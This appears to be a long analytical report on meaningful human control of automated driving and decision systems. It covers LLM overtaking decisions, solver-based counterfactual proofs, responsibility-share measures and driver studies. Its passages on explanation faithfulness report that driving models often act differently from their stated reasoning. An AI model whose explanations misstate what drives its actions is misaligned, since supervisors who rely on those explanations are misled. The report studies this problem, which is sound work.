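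The effect of a car behind reversed between the two stages. In stage 2, when there was an oncoming car, having a car behind raised the odds of overtaking almost fourfold. On the otherwise empty road in stage 1, it cut overtaking from 23 runs to 12 with long explanations, and from 29 to 1 with short ones. The regression can't show this reversal because it has one coefficient for this factor and covers only scenes with an oncoming car.

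The length of the explanation has the largest coefficient, although it is not a reason for or against overtaking. With 8.5 seconds to collision, limiting the explanation to a few sentences lowers the predicted probability from 74% to 4%. Like the car that stopped for any change in the scene, the model is responding to something irrelevant.

Long explanations are also too slow to be practical. In the scene with an oncoming car, the model took about 20 seconds to answer with tree of thought and no length limit, but under 6 seconds when limited to a few sentences. Suryana and colleagues therefore used short explanations when they connected the model to a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was approaching. They took this to confirm their results, but staying behind is the opposite of the behaviour for which they had chosen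 tree of thought.

### Following an instruction and responding to a reason

When the prompt stated the reasons, GPT-4.1 went from never overtaking to usually overtaking in the same scene. Since only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that the added text caused the change, though Suryana and colleagues more cautiously call it an association. It is weaker evidence of tracking, since GPT-4.1 may have overtaken only because the text permitted it. Without the added text, the models had treated the double line as a prohibition, and the text told them to treat legality as one consideration among several.

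Language models readily adopt norms stated in a prompt. In one experiment in *The Culture Within* (2026), prompts gave three models a norm, attributed to a local guide, that contradicted what they would otherwise have answered about a country's customs. The models resisted the norm in only 5 to 7.5% of their answers.

A defender of CARE-Drive could reply that people have to convey their reasons to a machine somehow, and a prompt is one way to do it. If a car acts on the priorities a policymaker writes down, it is tracking the policymaker's reasons. That is fair, but the experiment then has to vary those priorities. One version of the prompt could rank legality immediately after safety, and another could rank efficiency there. On the empty road, the car should stay behind under the first version and overtake under the second.

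A third version should replace the reasons with the sentence "You may cross the line when it is safe." If this produced the same decisions as the 13 reasons in all 120 conditions, the reasons would have contributed only permission to cross. Stage 2 cannot rule this out because Suryana and colleagues never ran it without the reasons.

Tracking also requires the car to respond to reasons in the scene. In stage 2 the picture never changed and the written description gave the time to collision as a number, so a model could have passed this part of the test without looking at the picture. A test could rule this out by keeping the text fixed and editing the picture, for example by removing the oncoming car or moving it closer.

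In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's answers respond to its stated reasons. They ask the model a question about a picture, edit something its explanation cites, check that the rest of the picture is intact, and ask again. Across 300 pictures, 80 of them of driving, the six models' answers and explanations both fitted the edited picture only 44 to 60% of the time.

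A model's decision can correctly stay the same after a stated reason is removed. If a car stays behind because of an oncoming car and a swerving cyclist, it should still stay behind when the oncoming car is removed, but its explanation should no longer mention the oncoming car. Ding and colleagues also warn that passing the test shows only that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency.

The tester needs to know in advance which edits to a scene should change the model's decision. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a traffic scene by their effect on the car. A green light is *active* if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is *dormant* because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road. A parked car out of the way is a *distractor*. Removing an active object should change the decision, unless another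 reason still supports it, and removing a distractor should not.

A model's answers about which objects matter are a poor guide to its driving, though asking for them would be quicker. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between answering such causal questions correctly and predicting the car's path accurately.

### Calibrating on the expected answer

Stage 1 selects the configuration that most often gives the experts' answer, and in its first step that answer is always "overtake". A program that always printed "overtake" would have scored 30 out of 30 and advanced to the next step. The selection therefore favours a tendency to overtake as much as sensitivity to reasons.

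Suryana and colleagues continued with the two configurations that scored 100%, whereas the average over all nine configurations with stated reasons was 62%. Selecting those two inflates the size of the effect, but it doesn't account for the basic finding, because no configuration overtook when no reasons were stated.

A better calibration would include scenes in which experts recommend staying behind, such as a blind bend or an oncoming car two seconds away. The experimenters would need to ask the experts about each scene separately. They would then choose the configuration that best distinguishes the two kinds of scene and test it on scenes they hadn't used to choose it. On the existing figures, this might well have favoured short explanations. With these, GPT-4.1 overtook in 29 of 30 runs on the empty road and in none with an oncoming car.

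### Which of the thirteen reasons mattered

Since the prompt contains either all 13 reasons or none, the results can't show which of them changed the decision. The change might be due entirely to efficiency, the cyclist's comfort, or the rule for weighing them. The environment and the driver's vigilance seem unlikely to have contributed, but the data don't rule them out. The prompt with reasons is also longer, and extra text can affect a model's decision regardless of what the text means.

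A tester could leave out one reason at a time, then state only one reason at a time. With 30 runs each, these 26 prompts would require 780 decisions, less than a quarter of the number in stage 2. Both tests are necessary because if efficiency and comfort are each enough to make the model overtake, removing either one changes nothing, and a tester who only removed reasons would conclude that neither mattered. To detect the effects of combinations, the tester could include a random half of the reasons in each run and estimate the effect of each reason and each pair. Two further prompts, one with the reasons reworded and one with irrelevant text of the same length, would show how much of the effect comes from wording and length.

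### Does the explanation guide the decision?

All 360 explanations in the second step of stage 1 stated that crossing the line was illegal, so ignorance of the law does not explain why GPT-4.1 chose to overtake. The explanations do not show, however, that the considerations they list produced the decisions. Suryana and colleagues left out a condition in which the model gives only its decision because they wanted access to its internal reasoning, but they also say that a written explanation may not provide that access.

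One can test whether an explanation influences a decision by changing the explanation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with four models that write out their reasoning and then produce a path for the car. They kept the camera images the same, altered the reasoning (for instance, from "nudge left" to "nudge right") and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

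Alpamayo-1.5 was the most consistently sensitive model, but even its strongest change of meaning moved the path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, changes of meaning averaged 3%, while deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler averaged 16%. The presence of reasoning therefore mattered more than its meaning in those two models. A similar effect could explain why the length of the explanation mattered so much in CARE-Drive.

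The three GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and are several generations old by December 2026. Although GPT-5.2 was already available, Suryana and colleagues left it out because of access and cost. Their code is public, but no one seems to have published a replication on a newer model, so their GPT-4.1 percentages may not hold for current systems.

More recent models, however, still often produce paths that don't match the driving they describe. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compared the steering and acceleration that ten models described with the paths they then produced in rare situations such as accidents and road works. GPT-5.6 Luna's path matched its full description in 39% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's did in 33%. The mismatch may be partly due to the difficulty of turning "slow down" into a series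 of coordinates, which CARE-Drive avoids by asking only for a choice between two options.

Eight of the ten models would have driven better if they had done what their reasoning described. The exceptions, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, planned the best paths but were among the least likely to follow their own reasoning. A model can therefore respond well to the scene and still give a misleading account of why. Such a model might satisfy tracking, which depends on how the car behaves, but a person supervising the car through its explanations would misunderstand what it was responding to.

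CARE-Drive could include such a test. The tester would take an explanation written by GPT-4.1, reverse one consideration in it (say, from "the cyclist is uncomfortable" to "the cyclist is at ease"), return it to the model and ask for a decision. A paraphrase of the original explanation would serve as the control. If the decision changed no more often than with the paraphrase, that would be evidence that the stated consideration had not influenced it.

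## Proving counterfactual claims about decision code with a solver

Running a driving model 30 times in one situation shows how often it overtakes there, but not what it would do in situations nobody tried. Investigators who have the program's code can sometimes prove what it would do in every situation of a certain kind. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this after a program has caused harm. As in a cross-examination, a lawyer or regulator asks what the program would have done if the facts had been different, and automated reasoning tools derive the answer from the code.

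### Turning a program into a formula

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road 9 m ahead. The car braked, but too late. The manufacturer claims that in every situation that differs only in the pedestrian's position, from 5 to 25 m ahead, the car would have braked. In this invented example, the code receives the distance d in metres and applies three rules:

- if d is at most 12.00, brake (the rule for the short-range sensor);
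- otherwise, if d is at least 12.02, brake (the rule for the long-range sensor);
- otherwise, keep going.

An ordinary test runs the code with one particular value of d. *Symbolic execution* leaves d unknown, follows every path the program could take, and records the conditions and the result for each. Here it produces the formula

(d ≤ 12.00 and brake) or (d > 12.00 and d ≥ 12.02 and brake) or (d > 12.00 and d < 12.02 and keep going).

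A *satisfiability solver* searches for values that make a formula true. To check the manufacturer's claim, the investigator adds the conditions "5 ≤ d ≤ 25" and "keep going", so that any solution is a counterexample. The solver could return d = 12.01, which refutes the claim. If an engineer then changes 12.02 to 12.00, the car keeps going only if d is both above and below 12.00. The solver shows that no solution exists, which proves the claim for every distance in the range.

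Testing every half metre would have missed the gap, and testing 500 random distances would have had a 61% chance of missing it. With 3,000 random distances, that chance falls to 5%. The proof rules out gaps of any width in the repaired code, whereas random tests could still miss a narrower gap, no matter how many the code passed.

A car that braked all the time would also satisfy the manufacturer's claim, so the investigator needs a second query about an empty road.

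### One query in full

Judson and colleagues apply the method to a simulated crash. A self-driving car reaches an intersection where another car has the right of way. The other car signals a right turn but goes straight, and the self-driving car drives into its side. The self-driving car is at fault, but its behaviour fits three explanations. It may be a reasonable driver that relied on the signal, an impatient one that ignores the risk of a crash, or a "pathological" one that takes opportunities to crash, perhaps as part of insurance fraud.

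The investigator starts from the car's log and picks the moment when the car began to move. One query then consists of

- the recorded facts F: the other car's position is 1.376, its signal is "right", and so on for every input;
- the loosened facts L: the position is anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, the signal is any of the three possible ones, everything else is as recorded, and F itself is excluded;
- the claimed behaviour: the car moves.

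Excluding F ensures that what actually happened can't settle a question about what would have happened otherwise. Let P be the formula that symbolic execution produces from the code. The investigator can ask two forms of question:

- *Would* the car always have moved? It would if "L and P" implies "move" for all values of the inputs.
- *Might* the car ever have stayed where it was? It might if at least one set of values satisfies "L and P and not move".

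The solver answers the "would" question by looking for a counterexample, a set of values that satisfies "L and P and not move". Both questions therefore lead to the same search but have opposite answers. When the search succeeds, the investigator also gets the values and can use them to choose the next question.

Here the investigator chooses the range of possible worlds to consider, whereas Lewis's theory considers only the nearest ones. Judson and colleagues think it may be extremely difficult to define a measure of similarity for large programs and complex surroundings, so they trust a human expert to choose relevant scenarios. A "would" claim is stricter here than in Lewis's theory, since one exception anywhere in the range makes the answer "no". If the loosened facts contradict each other, no situation satisfies them and every "would" claim about them is true. An investigator should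 therefore check first that L describes at least one possible situation.

### Three cars and a health program

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The standard car lost many points for crashing. The impatient car lost none for crashing and gained points for speed. The pathological car gained 500 points for crashing and only 50 for reaching its destination.

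| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | No | Yes | Yes | 7.7–7.8 |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled, at any position from 1.0 to 1.5? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 |

The answers differ for each car, so the questions distinguish the three. The "yes" to the last question for the impatient car proves that, with everything else as recorded, neither the other car's signal nor its position in that range affects the decision. Sampling can't establish this about tracking over a large range, because failed attempts to make a car respond only suggest that it is unresponsive.

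The proof adds little when the question is only about signals, because only two other signals were possible and the investigator could have run the program twice. It is more useful when the position can vary. In 32-bit arithmetic, there are about 4 million numbers between 1.0 and 1.5. A computer could try them all, but a second coordinate with the same range would raise the number of combinations to almost 18 trillion.

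Varying the position also made the search much slower, because the program then had 19 possible paths instead of 3. Adding an irrelevant third car outside the intersection added no paths but roughly doubled the time. Judson and colleagues report that the "would" and "might" questions took almost equally long, as expected of identical searches. For the pathological car, however, the position question took 166 seconds in one form and 280 in the other.

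The answers are weaker evidence about the car's purpose. Judson and colleagues wanted to know whether, had it arrived first, the pathological car would have waited to "bait" the other car into the intersection. But the "no" to the last question shows only that it would have stopped for at least one combination of signal and position. A car designed to go by position alone, because drivers often forget to cancel their turn signals, could produce the same three answers. To show baiting, the investigator would have to examine when the car stops and ask narrower questions about those situations.

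The method can also find faults outside the decision model. In another example, a program calculates a person's body mass index and passes it to a decision tree that classifies their diabetes risk. The program is written for kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so it classifies someone weighing 250 pounds as low risk. The decision tree is correct, so testing it alone would not reveal the fault. The solver took four seconds to establish that the program would have classified the person as high risk at some other weight.

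That answer needs careful reading because the query set no limit on the weight. Using pounds and inches makes the index about 700 times too small. If a correct program classified a person as high risk from 200 pounds, this one would do so only from about 140,000 pounds. An investigator who limited the query to realistic weights would probably get the answer "never", which is a much clearer sign of the fault.

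### Neural networks

The three cars had learned to drive, but Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work. In *soid* (2024), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues published the tool with a graphical interface for people who don't program, but still left such networks to future work.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) later tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code, with up to 15 minutes per problem. On average, the verifiers solved 11% correctly and gave wrong answers to 3%. Only one solved any of the 296 problems about networks trained by reinforcement learning, and it solved 80. Progress has been uneven, with one tool solving 162 of the 912 problems in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 (with ten wrong answers) and 114 in 2026.

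Specialised verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, but they usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds after every operation. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with SoftSign, a function used inside some networks, which should never fall as its input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to 15.000003. Such errors can add up across a network and invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by using a solver that models the computer's own arithmetic, but this makes the search slower.

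In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) checked a network that chooses whether a car on a single-lane highway brakes, accelerates or does neither. They first proved which choices keep the car from hitting the one in front, on a trip of any length, and then searched for situations in which the network makes a different choice. The 3.6-hour search showed that the network was unsafe. The counterexamples led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting and 3,593 when the car in front braked. A tester who used only the default setting would have missed most of these crashes.

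Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator did not match its specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original configuration it lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, and they had to train a new network with different settings.

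### What the formula leaves out

Judson and colleagues' method examines one decision at a time and does not model how the surroundings respond. In the pedestrian example, the solver can prove that the repaired car would brake at every distance from 5 to 25 m. But a car travelling at 10 m/s and decelerating at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it would still hit anyone who stepped out closer than that. Conversely, the original gap might do little harm if the car decides again a tenth of a second later, when it is a metre closer. Proving that the car avoids the pedestrian requires adding the laws of motion, as Prebet and colleagues do.

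The proof also covers only the variables in the code. If the perception software fails to detect a person in a wheelchair, the decision code never receives their distance. The car could run them over without contradicting the proof, which concerns what the code does once it has a distance. Extending the proof to the perception network would also require defining "a pedestrian 9 m ahead" in terms of camera pixels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that engineers can express, along with scale, among the current obstacles to verifying neural networks.

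Changing one variable while keeping the rest can also describe an impossible situation, such as a visible pedestrian 20 m ahead when a lorry blocks the view beyond 10 m. The investigator has to notice this and think of the right questions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related method in which an expert asks, for example, what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly or the pedestrian had been visible earlier. Its model of the surroundings includes chance, whereas Judson and colleagues assume that the program always does the same thing with the same inputs. The paper acknowledges that writing the questions is a heavy burden on the expert, and it proposes more automated alternatives.

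Even a complete proof about the car's behaviour would not show whose reason that behaviour served. The purpose of braking might be to protect the pedestrian, to comply with the law or to spare the manufacturer a lawsuit, and the formula would be the same. If no input reflects a passenger's hurry, the investigator can conclude without a solver that the car cannot respond to it.

It is harder to test whether a system tracks reasons that its designers built in. Suppose the law requires cars to leave cyclists 1.5 m, and the programmers wrote 1.5 into the code. A solver can prove that the car always plans to leave that much room. But to track the law, the car would also have to leave 2 m if the law required it, and that depends on whether the manufacturer would update the software. A solver cannot prove this from the code, because the code does not describe the people who maintain it.

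## Measuring the human's actual part in control

Researchers have used two methods to measure what people contribute to the control of machines they use or supervise. Two engineers in Tel Aviv calculate how much the person and the machine each contribute to a joint decision. Researchers in Delft compare the behavior of drivers in partly automated cars with how much control the drivers feel they have.

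### The person's share of a decision

The soldier in the first section, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, adds nothing to the decision, because anyone who sees the light can predict the press. Douer and Meyer (2018) turn this idea into a measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They calculate how much uncertainty about the outcome remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. On their assumptions, this remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

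They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a decision X has possible results with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has only 0.14 bits, because the result is almost certain beforehand. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. When a person makes the final decision X after seeing an alarm Y,

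person's share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

The share is 0 if the alarm determines the decision and 1 if the person decides independently of it. Douer and Meyer call it "causal responsibility", but it measures average influence over many decisions. Theories of actual causation address whether someone's action caused a particular harm.

Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject factory items, 40% of which are defective. Defective items tend to be longer, but the lengths overlap, and by eye alone the inspector does no better than the poor alarm in the table. Accepting a defective item is twice as bad as rejecting an intact one. The table shows what an ideal inspector who knows exactly how reliable the alarm is would do.

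| | Good alarm | Poor alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items that set it off | 87% | 69% |
| Intact items that set it off | 13% | 31% |
| Inspector rejects after a red light | 98% | 79% |
| Inspector rejects after a green light | 1% | 16% |
| Uncertainty about the decision, H(X) | 0.98 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Uncertainty left once the light is known, H(X\|Y) | 0.12 bits | 0.68 bits |
| **Inspector's share** | **12%** | **69%** |

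With the good alarm, the inspector still makes every decision and can overrule any red light, but rarely has reason to. Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that needs an operator's approval. In their calculations, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop may achieve very little.

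They also find that an operator who must authorise each attack has the same share as one who can only veto it, because both receive the same information. This result depends on the model leaving out time. An operator who has three seconds to veto an attack is in a much worse position than one who can stop it by doing nothing.

### What people did with the alarm

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students, who judged rectangles on a screen as if they were factory items. For half the students, the long and short rectangles overlapped so much in length that they were hard to tell apart. Each student judged 100 items with each of the two alarms, and the first 50 in each set were practice.

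| Student's own judgement | Alarm | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

A second experiment gave 30 students with poor judgement an alarm that caught almost every defective item but also went off for 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted a share of 73%, and the students' actual share was 85%. With the ordinary good alarm, their share was 43% instead of the predicted 12%, which repeated the earlier result.

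Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares correlate at 0.98, so the model ranks the situations well. It is much less accurate about the size of the share when a person who judges poorly alone has an accurate alarm, which is the case that matters most for advanced machines. People's influence was then almost four times what the model predicted. They overestimated their own ability and would have made better decisions by following the alarm.

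The students' ratings of their own contribution also followed the measured share closely. These ratings came from three questions about reliance, such as whether the student had used the alarm's indications to choose an action. They show that people can judge roughly how much they relied on a machine, but not whether those people felt answerable for the result, which the tracing condition requires.

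### The dairy operator

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports a full tank as empty. If the operator flushes that tank, the factory loses about 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production.

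Operators estimate that they remember correctly 90% of the time whether a tank is full. Since 99.975% of alerts are true, a tank that the operator remembers as full is still 99.8% likely to be empty. Flushing it therefore loses 11 shekels on average, while checking it wastes 748. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share is zero.

Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility to the operator in the story, whereas the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief assigned full responsibility. Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, but they think the managers were blaming someone who had rightly trusted the machine.

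The managers have a better case than the zero suggests. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. Someone 99.9% certain that the tank was full should have put the chance of a false alert at 20%, and then checking would have been cheaper than flushing. The operator may not have known that the tank had just been filled, but the supervisor did, and complained that the operator should have called. The model averages over all alerts and includes only two options, flushing or climbing, so it leaves out what a phone call could have achieved that morning.

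### After an accident

An investigator cannot calculate entropies from a single accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two further measures for individual decisions. Let P be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible situations using all the available information. Let P(machine) be the probabilities based only on the machine's information, and P(person) those based only on what the person observed. The person's share of the information is

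D(P, P(machine)) / [D(P, P(machine)) + D(P, P(person))],

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The other measure is how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where U is the expected value of an action, given everything the person knew.

In their example, an alarm reports a danger. The danger is 72% likely to be real based on the alarm alone, 1% based on the person's own observation, and 8% based on both. The person ignores the alarm, and the danger turns out to be real. The person's share of the information is 79%, and ignoring the alarm has a reasonableness score of 1, the highest possible. An investigator could use these scores to defend someone who made a good decision but was unlucky.

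Douer and Meyer suggest applying the measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. But the reasonableness score depends on the unit the investigator uses. An action whose expected value is one dollar below the best scores 0.37 in dollars and practically 0 in cents. The information share is also limited because it describes an ideal reasoner. Someone who made the same observation but blindly obeyed the alarm would also get 79%.

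### Influence without control

Douer and Meyer propose the share as a measure of meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that some influence is necessary for control, so a higher share need not mean more control.

Replacing the good alarm with the poor one raises the inspector's measured share from 12% to 69%, even though more defective items get through. A regulator who required a share of at least 50% would therefore give manufacturers a reason to make their alarms worse. An inspector who ignored the alarm and tossed a coin would also score 100%.

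H(X|Y) can be 0 even for a careful supervisor. Suppose someone examines every alert and would overrule any false one, but the alarm happens to make no mistakes. The supervisor's decisions always match the alarm, so H(X|Y) is 0, as it is for the soldier with the button. The two differ only in what they would do if the machine were wrong. Tracking depends on such counterfactuals, which cannot be inferred from observed frequencies if the machine never errs.

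The premise is doubtful if "the human" means the operator. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, Douer and Meyer put the driver's contribution at zero. Yet the car does what the driver, the designers and the pedestrian all want, so it may track their reasons very well even though the driver does nothing. Douer and Meyer also count the designers' choices towards the machine's share, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control to come from designers.

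The share is also a poor measure of tracing, because someone can determine an outcome without understanding the machine or expecting to answer for it. Calvert and Mecacci's tracing score multiplied knowledge by capacity, so it at least took knowledge into account.

The measure is still useful as a warning. If an organisation holds an operator fully responsible and the operator's share is close to zero, someone should check whether the operator could have acted differently. This requires a test of the operator's abilities as well as a record of their decisions.

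### Four properties to look for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stays within it. An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds what the system ought to do there. A hammer can injure people, for example, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
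2. Humans and machine have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities.
3. The relevant humans have the ability and authority to control the system. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. People must know that they are responsible when they make a decision (the forward link), and others must be able to find the decisions behind an outcome (the backward link).

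They admit that the links in the fourth property may require more than the original tracing condition does. The third property explains the problem at the dairy, where the managers gave the operator more responsibility than the operator's knowledge could support.

### What Tesla drivers expected

Research on drivers began with a looser notion of tracking. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a manoeuvre, such as braking, near a word such as "safe" or "trust", and judged from each whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

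| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described the car failing to do what they wanted, but about a quarter of the passages about feeling safe described such a failure too. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because their foot was almost always on the accelerator, ready to override it. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be.

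The strong association is partly a result of the method, because the researchers took both the feeling and the car's success from the same few sentences. A driver who says that the car "made an unsafe lane change" reports both at once. The study also counts only the driver's reasons. If a driver wanted to cut in front of a cyclist and the car did so, this would count as successful tracking.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

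*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) reports a study that measured drivers' behaviour separately from their feelings. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university in Delft, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. The automation steered along a pre-recorded path. Once in every automated drive, it headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would hit them unless the driver intervened.

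Each participant drove four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel continuously, so each can sense the other's input. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has relaxed for a second.

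After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Three concerned the second property (the car understood me, I understood the car, we were working together), one concerned the third (I had sufficient control), and one concerned the fourth (I felt responsible). The other two were about safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the first property because both modes had the same moral domain.

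George and colleagues predicted that the modes would differ on eight behavioural measures and confirmed four of the differences. With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the failure, kept a longer time to collision, needed less peak force and intervened more often. But the study defined the start of a reaction and an intervention differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the differences in reaction time and number of interventions. The modes did not clearly differ in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other, how often the driver reversed the steering, how jerky the ride was or how far the car strayed from its path.

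Drivers also gave shared control higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these results as tentative because they had not predicted them and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

The links between behaviour and feelings were weaker. The data confirmed one of fifteen predictions: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). The data contradicted another prediction. Drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (p = 0.014). George and colleagues speculate that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. With fifteen tests, one result at p = 0.014 could easily be chance, but the result about opposing forces is too strong to dismiss this way.

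### When feelings mislead

The car in the simulator followed the same kind of pre-recorded path whatever the driver intended, so a high rating for "the car understood my intentions" meant only that the path happened to suit the driver. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the steering forces, without making the car adapt to the driver. This is useful for comfort, but a manufacturer could also use it to raise its ratings without improving tracking.

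Felt responsibility can mislead in the opposite direction. Participants reported feeling highly responsible in both modes, probably because they were instructed to intervene when the car behaved unsafely. George and colleagues worry that drivers may accept responsibility even when a system's limits leave them unable to fulfil it. Such drivers would lack the ability that the third property requires, despite having the awareness needed for the forward link.

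The ratings therefore measure the second and third properties only as the driver experiences them. They cover the forward link for one person but leave out the backward link, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Douer and Meyer's share concerns only the third property, since it measures whether the person's decisions make a difference but not whether the person could make better decisions. Neither method shows whether a system stays within its moral domain.

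Planting a failure tests ability more directly. Reaction time and time to collision show whether a driver can regain control when the car goes wrong, regardless of how the driver feels. An experimenter could test the inspector in the same way, by inserting false alarms at a known rate and counting how many the inspector catches. This would distinguish the careful supervisor from the soldier with the button even if the alarm had never failed before.

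Understanding needs a different test. Before a drive, the experimenter could ask participants what the car will do when it comes up behind a motorcyclist, then compare their answers with what it does. This would measure their knowledge of the car's capabilities, which the first clause of the tracing condition requires. The questionnaire measures only their confidence in that knowledge. But the person who satisfies the tracing condition may be an engineer who never sits in the simulator and so would not be tested.

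## Foreseeability in causal models of designers and operators

Whether an engineer could have foreseen a harm depends on what they could have known when they designed the machine and whether their choice led to the harm. Structural causal models can represent both, and unlike the entropy measures in the previous section, they can describe a single accident.

### A model with three variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that fix each variable's value. Suppose a delivery robot reverses into someone standing behind it. Its designer had fitted a new, cheap rear sensor, which low sun can blind, instead of an established one. A remote operator could have stopped the robot but was looking at another screen. Let

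- D = 1 if the designer chose the new sensor, and 0 if they chose the established one;
- O = 1 if the operator pressed stop, and 0 if not;
- H = 1 if the robot hit the person, and 0 if not.

The sun was low that evening, and the established sensor would have coped with it, so

H = D × (1 − O).

With D = 1 and O = 0, H is 1. To find what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable by hand and recalculates, leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting either D to 0 or O to 1 makes H equal 0. The harm depended on both the designer's and the operator's choices, so the equation alone does not determine who should answer for it.

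Setting a variable is different from looking up cases in which it had that value. If the company sends robots with the new sensor mainly to quiet streets, its records may show fewer accidents with the new sensor than with the established one. In the model, we can change the sensor and keep the street the same.

### Three ways to connect the human

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares three designs for a self-driving car with a person on board. The software's own routine (R), a separate emergency brake (E) or the person (P) can make the car take evasive action (T). S is the command that the driving software sends. Each variable is either true or false.

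| Design | Software's command | Car evades if | Car evades if the software has frozen (S set to false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human can take over | S = R | S or E or P | E or P |
| The machine moderates the human's input | S = R or P | S or E | E |
| The human has no influence | S = R | S or E | E |

While the software works, the "take over" and "moderates" designs behave identically under these equations, since the car evades whenever R, E or P is true, so tests of a working car would not reveal the difference between them. If S is set to false, a person can still make the car evade in the "take over" design, but not in the "moderates" design, where their input passes through the software. Kacianka and Pretschner also note that the moderated design requires deciding whether the person or the software can override the other, and "or" is only the simplest answer.

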